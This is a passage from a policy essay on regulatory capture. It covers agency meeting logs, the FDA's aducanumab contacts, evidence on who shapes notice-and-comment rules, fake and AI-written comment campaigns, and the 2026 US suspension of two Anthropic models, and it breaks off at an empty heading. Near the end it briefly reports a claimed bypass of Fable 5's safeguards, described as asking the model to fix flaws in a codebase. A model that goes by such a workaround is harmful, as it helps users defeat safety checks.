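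*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) compares the Federal Reserve's meeting records with how share prices moved when the Fed announced proposed rules. Shares in firms that had met the Fed beforehand did better than shares in comparable firms that had not, which suggests that investors thought the proposals favoured the firms that had met it. The firms may have differed in other ways, and investors can be wrong about what a rule is worth. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt the *Home Box Office* rule, which left most contacts before a proposal private.

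All of these studies concern general rules. For approvals there is no comparable count, partly because so few regulators publish the data.

### Whether logs changed behaviour

None of this research compares lobbying before and after an agency started a log. The banks in Krawiec's study kept asking for meetings while the agencies were publishing the lists, so publication evidently did not keep them away. That is unsurprising, since meeting a regulator is legal and often useful. Publication might have made the conversations more careful, but that cannot be determined from a list of names and dates.

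There is better evidence that people move their conversations or stop reporting them. The Obama White House began publishing its visitor records in 2009. The next year, the New York Times reported in *Across From White House, Coffee With Lobbyists* that officials were meeting lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop, which the records did not cover.

The US lobbying register is also incomplete. The political scientist Tim LaPira sampled people listed in a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists and looked for them in the official register. In a 2013 article for the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, he estimated that there was about one unregistered lobbyist for every registered one. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, looked at lobbyists who were active in 2011 but reported nothing in 2012. About 46% of them still worked for the same employer.

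Many of these people were probably within the law. Someone who spends 15% of their time on lobbying does not have to register, and some who left the register really had changed jobs. Official audits do not show how many broke the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, checks each year whether registered lobbyists can document what they reported, but its mandate does not include finding people who should have registered and didn't.

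### Aducanumab

The most detailed record of private contacts during an approval comes from the case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, even though the regulator kept a poor log. The drug reduces amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits found in the brains of people with the disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large, identically designed trials in March 2019 after an independent committee judged them unlikely to succeed. The final data from one trial suggested that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the data from the other did not.

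*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, used more than 500,000 pages of documents to reconstruct contacts between Biogen and the FDA over the drug. In May 2019, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the trial data at a neurology conference with Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June. The two sides agreed there to analyse the trials together in a "working group", and in July they decided to meet several times a week.

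*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later report by the US health department's inspector general, found far fewer meetings recorded in the FDA's official approval file than the congressional staff had counted.

| What investigators counted, July 2019 to July 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Meetings documented in the FDA's approval file | 5 |
| Working-group meetings found by congressional staff | At least 40 |
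| All meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges found by congressional staff | At least 115 |
| Calls and email exchanges with no official record beyond scheduling emails | At least 66 |

The congressional numbers are approximate. The detailed breakdown lists 52 working-group meetings and 66 other contacts, 118 in all, but the true total is unknown because the FDA's internal review could not find a "clear record" of the agency's informal contacts with Biogen. An FDA reviewer told the investigators that Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency.

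In September 2019 the agency's statistical reviewer told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. After the statisticians raised their concerns, they received no more invitations to the working group.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts for advice. It normally gives such panels its own analysis and the company's in separate documents, but this time Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a single document together. In October the FDA had asked Biogen to take a paragraph written by FDA staff and move it into the company's section. The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. None of the 11 experts recommended approval.

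The FDA had spent nine months considering a traditional approval, which requires evidence that the drug helps patients. An internal council responded unfavourably to this in April 2021. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, based on the reduction in plaques, and it approved the drug on 7 June. It had never asked the outside experts about accelerated approval, and three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, but few patients received the drug, and the company announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it.

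### How strong is the case for capture?

The record contains some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Biogen set out to work closely with the FDA, and its internal papers describe a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". The contacts went beyond normal practice, and the critics inside the agency were no longer part of the discussion.

Other facts are evidence against capture by the company. Dunn suggested the first formal meeting, and the FDA proposed the working group. The FDA also recommended a label covering all Alzheimer's patients, although Biogen's experts worried that the trials had included only people in the early stages. Biogen accepted the broad label. The officials may have been desperate for a treatment, or too invested in a project they had helped to build. The internal review criticised the joint document but found that the FDA's contacts with Biogen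 before the company applied were appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment.

Even a modest public log could have helped here. If the FDA had posted each meeting within two business days, outsiders would have known by autumn 2019, more than a year before the experts voted, that the agency was meeting Biogen several times a week. If the entries had named the participants, readers could have noticed that the statisticians had stopped attending. Instead, Public Citizen complained about the collaboration only in December 2020, after the joint document had become public.

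### What changed at the FDA

The congressional committees told the FDA to record every substantive contact with companies, to set rules for joint briefing documents and to update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. The FDA's internal review had recommended the first two in May 2021, and 15 months later the agency was still working on them. When the committees' report appeared, the FDA told ABC News that it had begun making changes in line with the recommendations, according to Good Morning America. Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* reported that most FDA drug offices outside oncology would probably keep using separate briefing documents.

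The inspector general's review suggests that poor records were not unique to aducanumab. It covered 24 drugs and found evidence of 152 meetings with companies. The files held full minutes for 50% of these meetings, a short summary for 26% and only a mention for the other 24%. One reviewer, for example, noted that a follow-up meeting had taken place to discuss "items remaining" from an earlier one. The investigators chose ten of the drugs because people they interviewed had concerns about them, so the percentages may not be typical.

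The inspector general asked the FDA to specify which meetings its staff must document and how. The FDA replied that it had already updated its procedures and saw no need for further changes. The inspector general's office closed the recommendation as implemented in May 2026, according to its web page.

These reforms should give investigators better files, but they do not create a public log. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions* reported that the FDA's drug centre no longer routinely posts the minutes of its mid-cycle and late-cycle meetings with companies, or some of its correspondence with them. The centre explained that it was giving priority to the most scientifically meaningful information, but a reader who suspects favouritism might give priority to the records of these contacts.

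### Access to Europe's AI code

The closest AI example so far is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Published in July 2025, the code is a general standard rather than an approval decision, and it gives companies one way to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

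The European Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the large sessions open to all participants. It announced the workshops publicly and explained that the code would apply mainly to developers. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were among the companies invited, while civil society groups had to rely largely on written comments and an online tool for submitting questions and voting on them. They argued that the extra access helped the companies weaken the code.

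The unequal access is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish. Developers know how their models work, and a code they could not follow would be useless. The drafts could also have changed because of written comments, pressure from governments or the chairs changing their minds. To separate these explanations, a reader would need a record of what each company requested at each workshop to compare with the next draft.

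The Commission's meeting rules apply to its own leaders and managers, so they may not cover outside experts who meet companies on its behalf. An AI regulator that relies on outside testers or advisers would have the same gap unless its log covered everyone working on the decision.

### Would logging stop useful conversations?

Companies and regulators have good reasons to talk. BIO (2025), the US biotechnology trade association, argues that early meetings help companies submit complete applications and settle problems before they cause another round of review. It considers meetings especially important for new kinds of product, where companies do not know what the regulator expects. The FDA made a similar defence after the aducanumab report, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies."

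A log does not forbid meetings, but the more serious worry is that people will say less in them. An engineer who suspects a flaw in a model may hesitate to mention it if competitors and journalists will read about it two days later. The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that this worry is reasonable, since newer officials spoke less in policy discussions once they expected the transcripts to be published.

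A log entry can be limited to what the company asked for, what it submitted and what the official replied, without exposing every half-formed remark as a transcript does. The regulator can withhold a suspected flaw until the developer has fixed it and still disclose that the meeting took place. Keeping a log also seems to take little time. Visitors to the FCC have written up every oral presentation since 2011, and Biogen was already keeping notes of its working-group meetings.

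### A log entry for an AI model

A useful log for model approvals would start when the developer and the regulator first discuss tests, and would apply even when nobody opposes the application. It would include informal contacts, although it could report simple questions about progress as a monthly total. The entry below continues the fictional case of Corvane and its model Larch 3, but a real entry would name everyone.

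| Field | Entry 37 |
|---|---|
| Contact | Video call on 4 March, 10:00 to 10:45, at Corvane's request |
| Participants | The Authority's deputy director and one reviewer; Corvane's head of safety testing and an outside lawyer |
| Request | Corvane asked to run the larger novice test after release instead of before it. |
| Argument | Corvane said that testing first would delay the release by three months. |
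| Reply | The deputy director said that she would consult the reviewers. She made no commitment. |
| Documents | Draft test plan (document 36). Two pages describing the tasks are in the sealed annex. |
| Authors | Corvane drafted the entry. The reviewer added the Authority's reply and confirmed the rest. |
| Posted | 6 March |

In the specimen statement of reasons, the Authority approved Larch 3 on condition that Corvane complete the larger test within four months. A reader with both documents can see that Corvane got what it had asked for, against the advice of two reviewers. This shows which of the director's reasons to check first, but it doesn't prove a favour, because the director did give reasons.

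The regulator also needs a way to find missing entries. An inspector could pick one working day in ten at random and compare the log with officials' calendars, phone records and messages. If the inspector caught every hidden contact on the days checked, an official who hid contacts on ten separate days would have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. If 66 contacts had gone unrecorded, each on a different day, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in a thousand.

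## Who files public comments, and whose comments change the outcome

Anyone may comment on a proposed US federal rule, including people whom officials would never invite to a meeting. Notice-and-comment should therefore give the public a better chance against industry than private lobbying does. But businesses file most of the comments on many rules, especially obscure ones. It is harder to tell whether their comments change the rules, because an agency may have other reasons for doing what a commenter asked.

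### Who takes part

The answer depends heavily on which rules researchers choose and how they count. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* covered all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy regulations from the Biden administration. Holm and Goodwin (2025) report in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that individuals sent 98% of them. But most of these people wrote anonymously, and the vast majority sent letters that organisations had drafted for a campaign.

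Holm and Goodwin, who work at the centre, then searched a larger set of 88,925 comments on the same five rules for technical terms. Organisations either covered many issues or examined one in detail. Most individuals sent versions of fewer than ten standard letters, nearly always about climate change. One man described cycling to work for more than 40 years in five cities, then pasted in a campaign's text. A word search can't measure the quality of an argument, but it does show how rarely people wrote about their own experience.

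Studies of less prominent rules found the opposite. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. A 2011 study by Wagner and colleagues covered 90 of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) air-toxics rules. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 rules made between the early 1980s and 2009: the EPA's rules requiring companies to test chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) workplace standards, and the FCC's broadcasting rules.

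| Rules studied | Business share of comments | Public-interest groups' share |
|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee, several agencies | Over 57% | 6% |
| Wagner and colleagues (2011), EPA air toxics | 81% | 4% |
| Wagner and colleagues (2021), EPA chemical tests | 89% | Under 5% |
| Wagner and colleagues (2021), OSHA | 66% | 1% |
| Wagner and colleagues (2021), FCC | 67% | 3% |

The OSHA row leaves out labour unions, which filed another 6% of the comments and took part in 87% of the rules. The FCC row excludes two rules that attracted thousands of comments from individuals.

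Money also affects which businesses comment. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and identified over 6,000 organisations among the commenters. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment than poorer ones of the same type, and commercial banks were more likely to comment than non-profit ones such as credit unions. "Business" is therefore too broad a category, since a small bank may find it as hard to be heard as a consumer group does.

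### Before the proposal and after the final rule

Comments are only part of what an agency hears. Wagner and colleagues used the EPA's docket indexes to follow the air-toxics rules from the first recorded contact to the last revision. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, bribes and cosy relationships, so any industry advantage there was more likely to come from the procedure than from corrupt staff.

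Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 recorded contacts with outside groups about each rule. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts, such as calls and meetings, and 86 written exchanges that began when the EPA requested information. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts. The true totals were probably higher, since the law did not require the agency to record contacts at this stage.

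One company official spent about nine months preparing a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really started work on its own draft. The political scientist Cary Coglianese interviewed the official, and Wagner and colleagues quote the interview.

Bargaining also continues after an agency publishes the final rule. The EPA revised about 70% of the air-toxics rules at least once after making them final, usually without inviting comments. Firms can also sue and then negotiate a settlement in private. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups commented on a rule about wood preserving, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had won changes during the comment period, did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undercut those changes.

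Environmental groups mainly affected when rules were issued. Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73% of the air-toxics rules by a deadline and, as far as Wagner and colleagues could tell, this was mostly or entirely because environmental groups had sued over missed deadlines. The EPA issued the rules sooner as a result, but this may have worked against the groups, since officials in a hurry depend more on industry for technical information.

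### Why a matching change may not be influence

Researchers usually measure influence by comparing the proposed rule with the final one. They record whether the agency made the rule stricter or weaker and check which commenters had asked for that change. Another method is to look for a commenter's wording in the preamble, the explanation an agency publishes with a final rule. Neither method alone can show that a comment caused a change.

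Rules could become weaker after the comment period regardless of who commented. An agency that expects to bargain might propose a stricter rule than it wants and then appear to give way. A firm that commented might have made the same request to a member of Congress or the White House, where it had more effect. The law may also favour deletions, because a court can require another round of comments if the final rule differs too much from the proposal, and an agency runs less risk of this when it removes a requirement than when it adds one.

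A comment can also match the outcome by chance. If an agency is equally likely to make a provision stricter, make it weaker or leave it alone, a comment that nobody read would still match the outcome a third of the time.

In the air-toxics study, the more comments industry filed on a rule, the more often the EPA weakened it, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). But the EPA also weakened rules more often when public-interest groups filed more comments, though those groups were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues explain that comments from the two sides rose together.

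Researchers can also miss a company's influence if it helped write the proposal, because its greatest success may be a final rule that matches the proposal.

### The case that business comments work

Despite those limits, the evidence points towards business influence on many rules. Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. That influence grew as businesses filed a larger share of the comments. The rules they studied attracted only about 42 comments each on average, so the result may not apply to a rule that makes the news.

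In the air-toxics study, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made 13 changes in response. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one, so industry's advantage did not come only from the number of its comments.

Those percentages are approximate. The EPA rarely identified the industry commenters behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had requested every change that weakened a rule. They also gave a minor paperwork change the same weight as a major change to an emissions limit. When two student coders classified the same material, they often disagreed, especially about the few changes that favoured public-interest groups.

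Carpenter and colleagues, who had data on organisations' wealth, found that text from wealthier organisations' comments was more likely to reappear in the preambles of final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. The legal and technical sophistication of the comments explained a large share of the wealthier organisations' advantage, while campaign donations and total spending on lobbying did not appear to explain much of it.

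A preamble can repeat an argument in order to reject it, so this is better evidence that an agency noticed an argument than that the argument changed its decision. Earlier studies of financial rules also reached conflicting results. One found that the Securities and Exchange Commission was more likely to cite organisations that devoted more resources to lobbying. Another examined thousands of comments to the same agency and found no link between an organisation's resources and the changes it won.

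### Agencies that reject most of what industry asks

The later study by Wagner and colleagues is the best reason not to treat a large business share of comments as proof of capture. The EPA rejected 56% of comments on its chemical testing rules and accepted 24%, and the researchers could not classify the rest. Industry usually faced no opposition and was the only side likely to sue. Most of the rules also date from the Reagan administration, which favoured deregulation.

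The EPA's scientists may have judged the comments on their merits, or the manufacturers may have won what they most wanted before the comment period began, because the scientists had already negotiated many of the rules with them. Someone with only the comments and the final rule could not tell which explanation was right. Of the changes the EPA did make that the researchers could classify as stricter or weaker, 91% weakened the rule.

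OSHA's rulemaking is stronger evidence against business control. Businesses filed two-thirds of the comments OSHA received, yet 51% of the changes to its rules made them stricter and 42% made them weaker. OSHA routinely holds hearings at which companies, unions and academics question each other's experts. In the cases the researchers examined closely, it accepted comments from academics and non-profit groups five to ten times as often as it rejected them, while it accepted industry comments about as often as it rejected them.

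One of those cases, a standard for formaldehyde, also shows how incomplete a docket can be. A senior OSHA official met monthly with a lawyer for the industry's trade association, but the docket index did not list the meetings. Unions also asked for meetings and received no reply. The final standard still tended to protect workers.

At the FCC, businesses often opposed each other. For example, satellite companies and broadcasters fought over how to predict the strength of television signals, because the method determined which viewers could buy satellite service. Small groups sometimes won. Advocates of low-power community radio persuaded the commission to reserve frequencies for such stations, and the commission sided with the advocates against the large broadcasters more often than not.

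Whether a comment changes the outcome also depends on what it asks for. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter asked only for clearer wording, but much less often when the comment was substantive. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed their policy because of them. A count of accepted comments can therefore exaggerate commenters' influence if many of those comments only asked for clearer wording.

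### Burying an agency in detail

Firms can also gain an advantage simply by filing a lot of material. Wendy Wagner, the law professor who led both studies above, calls this "information capture". A group that wants to challenge a rule in court generally has to raise its objection in a detailed comment first, and the agency has to answer significant comments or risk losing the case. A company therefore has reason to raise every objection it can think of and attach all the supporting data, which the agency and every other group must then spend staff time reading.

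Wagner and colleagues found no point at which raising more issues stopped producing more changes to the air-toxics rules. They could not tell whether firms filed so much to exhaust their opponents or because the rules were complicated, but the effect on small groups is much the same either way. Holm and Goodwin also describe organisations "packing the record" with enormous comments to use in later lawsuits.

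Richard Pierce, another law professor, blames the courts for much of the imbalance. He argued in The Regulatory Review that court enforcement of notice-and-comment systematically favours regulated firms. Judges expect an agency to explain why it rejected a comment that challenges its facts or its legal authority. The agency must therefore explain why it rejected a manufacturer's 40-page engineering study, but usually doesn't have to respond to a parent's letter about a child's asthma, even if it ought to know about it.

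Pierce is probably right about the incentive, but its strength varies. The EPA rejected most comments on its chemical testing rules, and firms challenged only three of the 38 rules as arbitrary. Weaker court review would also remove a protection that outsiders need, because a captured agency that could ignore difficult comments would ignore those from its critics first. Insurers, for example, got the decision on airbags and automatic seatbelts overturned because the agency had not discussed an obvious alternative.

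### Pressure campaigns

Public-interest groups often try to make up for having fewer experts by enlisting more supporters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* examined 21 EPA rules that had attracted mass comment campaigns. The EPA's changes matched what organised groups had requested 42% of the time and what mass campaigns had requested 26% of the time. Neither figure is far from the one-third that chance alone would produce in the simple example above. The EPA also changed 18 of the rules in several directions at once, so it is hard to say which side prevailed.

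Campaigns may have more effect on what an agency discusses. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that campaigns concentrate on a small share of policies. Most commenters supported the Obama administration's drafts and opposed the Trump administration's, which reflects the politics of the groups that recruited them. In *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (2022), Judge-Lord compared 13,179 draft rules with the final versions, using 42 million comments sent to 40 agencies. When groups complained that a draft would burden some communities unfairly, the final rule was more likely to address the issue. Judge-Lord reports in the *Conclusion* to a related study that this likelihood rose with the number of people who raised the issue.

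When an agency adds a paragraph on fairness, it commits itself to a position that critics can attack in court or in Congress, even if what a factory may emit doesn't change. Most individual letters achieve less than that.

### Fake commenters

Campaigns that rely on the number of comments encourage fraud. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

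Fake comments were filed on both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up responses or copied names from old lists. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to send more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

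The FCC said that it weighed arguments and did not count comments like votes. That is a reasonable defence of its decision, and it would probably have decided the same way without the fraudulent comments. The fraud still did damage, because journalists and members of Congress used the totals as evidence of public opinion, and people found comments under their names that they had never written.

### Comments written by AI

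Many of the FCC's fake comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases. Language models remove that clue by writing each comment differently. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this in 2019, when the government was deciding whether to approve Idaho's application to change its Medicaid health programme. He used an early language model to send 1,001 comments, more than half of all those the government received. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

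A larger case followed in southern California, where the regional air quality agency voted seven to five in June 2025 against rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a consultant had organised the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises its advocacy software as AI-powered. When agency staff contacted a few of the supposed commenters, at least three replied that they had not written to the agency. The board had also heard other objections, so the comments may not have decided the vote, but a false impression of public anger could matter most when a vote is close.

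Banning AI from comments would also hurt honest people who need help with a technical document. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that language models had helped write about 18% of the text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education. A tenants' group that cannot afford an engineer could use a model to find the ten relevant pages in a 2,000-page file.

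The same tools can make information overload worse. A company could once file only as many technical objections as its lawyers and engineers had time to write, but it can now produce thousands of plausible ones at almost no cost, and the agency still has to answer the significant ones. Software can help officials group similar comments, but a person has to check that it has not discarded a comment that describes a real flaw.

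A regulator can guard against false identities more easily than against AI-written comments. It could email every commenter a link to confirm their comment, contact a random sample of commenters, and require organisations to name whoever paid for a campaign. It should also avoid publishing totals for and against, because that gives people a reason to inflate them.

### Who answers consultations on AI

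Governments have held many consultations on AI policy, and there are good published breakdowns of who replied to two of the earlier ones. In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In 2020 the European Commission consulted on the White Paper that led to the EU's AI Act. The percentages below leave out individual respondents.

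| | US, 2023 | EU, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | About 1,440 | 1,215 |
| Individuals | About 1,250 | 406 |
| Businesses and their associations | 48% | 44% |
| Advocacy groups, including unions in the EU | 37% | 20% |
| Universities and research bodies | 15% | 19% |

The rest of the EU's responses came from public authorities and others. Businesses were the largest group of organisations in both consultations, but their share was far below the 81% for the air-toxics rules. The consultation questions were broad, the subject was in the news, and a philosopher or a union could answer without technical knowledge of chemical plants.

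The White House received more than 10,000 comments in 2025 on its plan for AI policy, and the European Commission received nearly 430 submissions in 2024 when it began work on its code of practice for general-purpose models. But a balanced consultation does not guarantee equal access afterwards. In the European case, model developers later had their own workshops with the chairs who drafted the code.

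Outside groups may also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. An official who hears a technical point only from a company has reason to doubt it, and will probably trust it more if a research institute or consumer group with different interests confirms it. These groups could help a company when its argument is good, as well as expose bad arguments.

### What carries over to approvals

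These percentages cannot be applied directly to approval decisions. Most approvals have no general comment period, so there may be no comments to count. Influence is also harder to measure because regulators rarely publish a draft decision to compare with the final one.

The EPA's chemical testing rules are probably the closest comparison to product approvals. Each rule concerned particular chemicals and a few manufacturers, attracted almost no press coverage and depended on technical details that the companies knew best. Public-interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules, and Wagner and colleagues found no issue on which commenters openly disagreed. An ordinary product approval, with one applicant and no organised opponent, might be similar.

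Rival firms sometimes file the opposing comments that would otherwise be missing, as they did at the FCC. This may work less well for AI models, because a developer that expects to apply next year might want the regulator to be lenient with a competitor now so that it can ask for the same treatment later.

In the air-toxics rules, most of the contact came before the public saw a proposal. Approval decisions have the same timing problem, because early talks about a test plan can put outsiders at just as great a disadvantage.

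Mass campaigns should matter less, because the number of letters is not evidence that a drug works or a model is safe. Individuals can still supply evidence that the applicant lacks. Patients know which side effects they would accept, and a hospital's security staff might know that they need two months to fix the kind of software flaw a new model can exploit.

### Paying for the missing side

If expertise explains much of the advantage that wealth brings, paying for poorer organisations to get expert help is a promising remedy. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that legal help and subsidies for these organisations may do more to reduce inequality in rulemaking than limits on campaign donations. Their result supports trying these measures but doesn't show that they would work, because it comes from a statistical model of who succeeded, not from a trial of subsidies.

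Some regulators already pay outsiders to take part. The California Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to cover the costs of a group that made a "substantial contribution" to a decision, and the utility recovers the money from its customers. Many of these cases concern a single company's prices or projects, so the model suits approvals well. But groups must usually cover their own costs first, without knowing whether the commission will find that their work qualifies. A group that depends on such payments may also hesitate to accuse the commission of favouritism. Congress has prohibited the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying outsiders to intervene in its licensing cases.

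An AI regulator could fund the grants by charging each applicant a fee, and have a separate body award them before the review begins. A grant of $300,000 would pay for 1,000 hours of expert work at $300 an hour, or about six months of one person's time. That would be a small cost to a frontier developer and enough to examine one or two safety claims seriously, but not the whole file.

A permanent public advocate would have more continuity. Most US states have an office that represents customers when a utility asks to raise its prices. The staff of these offices see similar applications year after year and can sign confidentiality agreements, so a similar office for AI could read the sealed annex that campaign groups cannot. But a firm has nearly as much reason to befriend the advocate as it does to befriend the regulator. The advocate should have a separate budget, and someone other than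 the regulator should appoint its head.

### Inviting people earlier and asking for less paper

Jim Rossi and Kevin Stack propose in *Representative Rulemaking* (2023) that an agency identify whose interests are missing from a proceeding and invite someone to represent them, because some affected groups don't comment even when anyone can. For an AI model with strong hacking abilities, that might mean inviting small hospitals and water companies, which would suffer from attacks but are unlikely to follow the regulator's docket.

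Because officials choose whom to invite, one who wants to help the applicant could pick a representative who knows little or already agrees with the company. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing whom it invited and who declined, and by letting outsiders nominate others. It would also have to pay people for their time, because otherwise a small hospital would be unlikely to take part.

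Early outreach helps only if people can still change something. The FCC often asks the public to define the problem, in an open-ended notice, before it drafts a rule. It then settles some issues and asks for more comments on the rest. Wagner and colleagues think other agencies could learn from this, partly because it lets people react to each other's evidence. But each new round favours whoever can afford to stay involved, and the FCC issued four further notices in its low-power radio proceeding. More than half of the private contacts recorded in the FCC's dockets came after the comment period had closed.

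One early round of public comment on an approval's test plan would probably be worth more than several later rounds. Outsiders could point out a missing test while the developer still had time to run it. The regulator could hold a second round on the draft decision and its proposed conditions, then explain what it changed and at whose request. Those explanations would let researchers study influence on approvals as they now study influence on rules.

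Limits on length could make both rounds easier to follow. US federal appeals courts generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, even in cases worth billions of dollars. A regulator could set a similar limit for each side's arguments and require every claim to cite a page in the docket. It should not limit the test data, because an applicant could use the limit as an excuse to leave out bad results. Groups with a common funder should have to share one allowance, so that a company can't avoid the limit by sending the same argument through five trade associations.

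## AI model reviews that publish no reasons: the United States and China

The public could not comment on the first US government reviews of frontier AI models, because officials opened no docket and announced no applications. In June 2026 they suspended two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. They cleared all three within four weeks of the suspension and published no reasons for any of these decisions. China has required companies to register public generative AI services since 2023. It publishes the names of the services it accepts, but not its reasons for accepting them.

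### An order that authorises no licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House pulled an earlier draft in May. Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the classified process to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to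 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Earlier agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for testing also made no provision for public transparency.

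The administration's defence rests on the disclaimer in section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer does not stop officials from restricting models under some other law, as they did ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, its most advanced public model, and Mythos 5, a version with stronger cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

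Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, and the government published no test results that would let anyone check it.

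The law required little explanation. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to explain denials and the usual right to court review. Even so, the legal basis was untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. For years it had also advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

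Mayer Brown also says that, according to public reporting, the letter came after an unnamed US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' guardrails. If the company was a competitor, the case would resemble RCA's warnings about FM radio. But the company may have been right, and a regulator should want to hear about a real flaw from anyone, including a competitor.

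Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) and asked for answers by 26 June. They asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, when officials first raised their concerns with the developer and what would persuade officials to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology. An adequate statement of reasons would have answered most of these questions from the start.

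On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The post cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach foreign military or intelligence users. This post came closer to a public reason than anything else in the episode, but it gave only a conclusion and not the evaluation behind it.

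The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says that Anthropic had made a set of security commitments in return. DW reports that these included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. The public learned of the terms because Reuters had seen a letter from Lutnick.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

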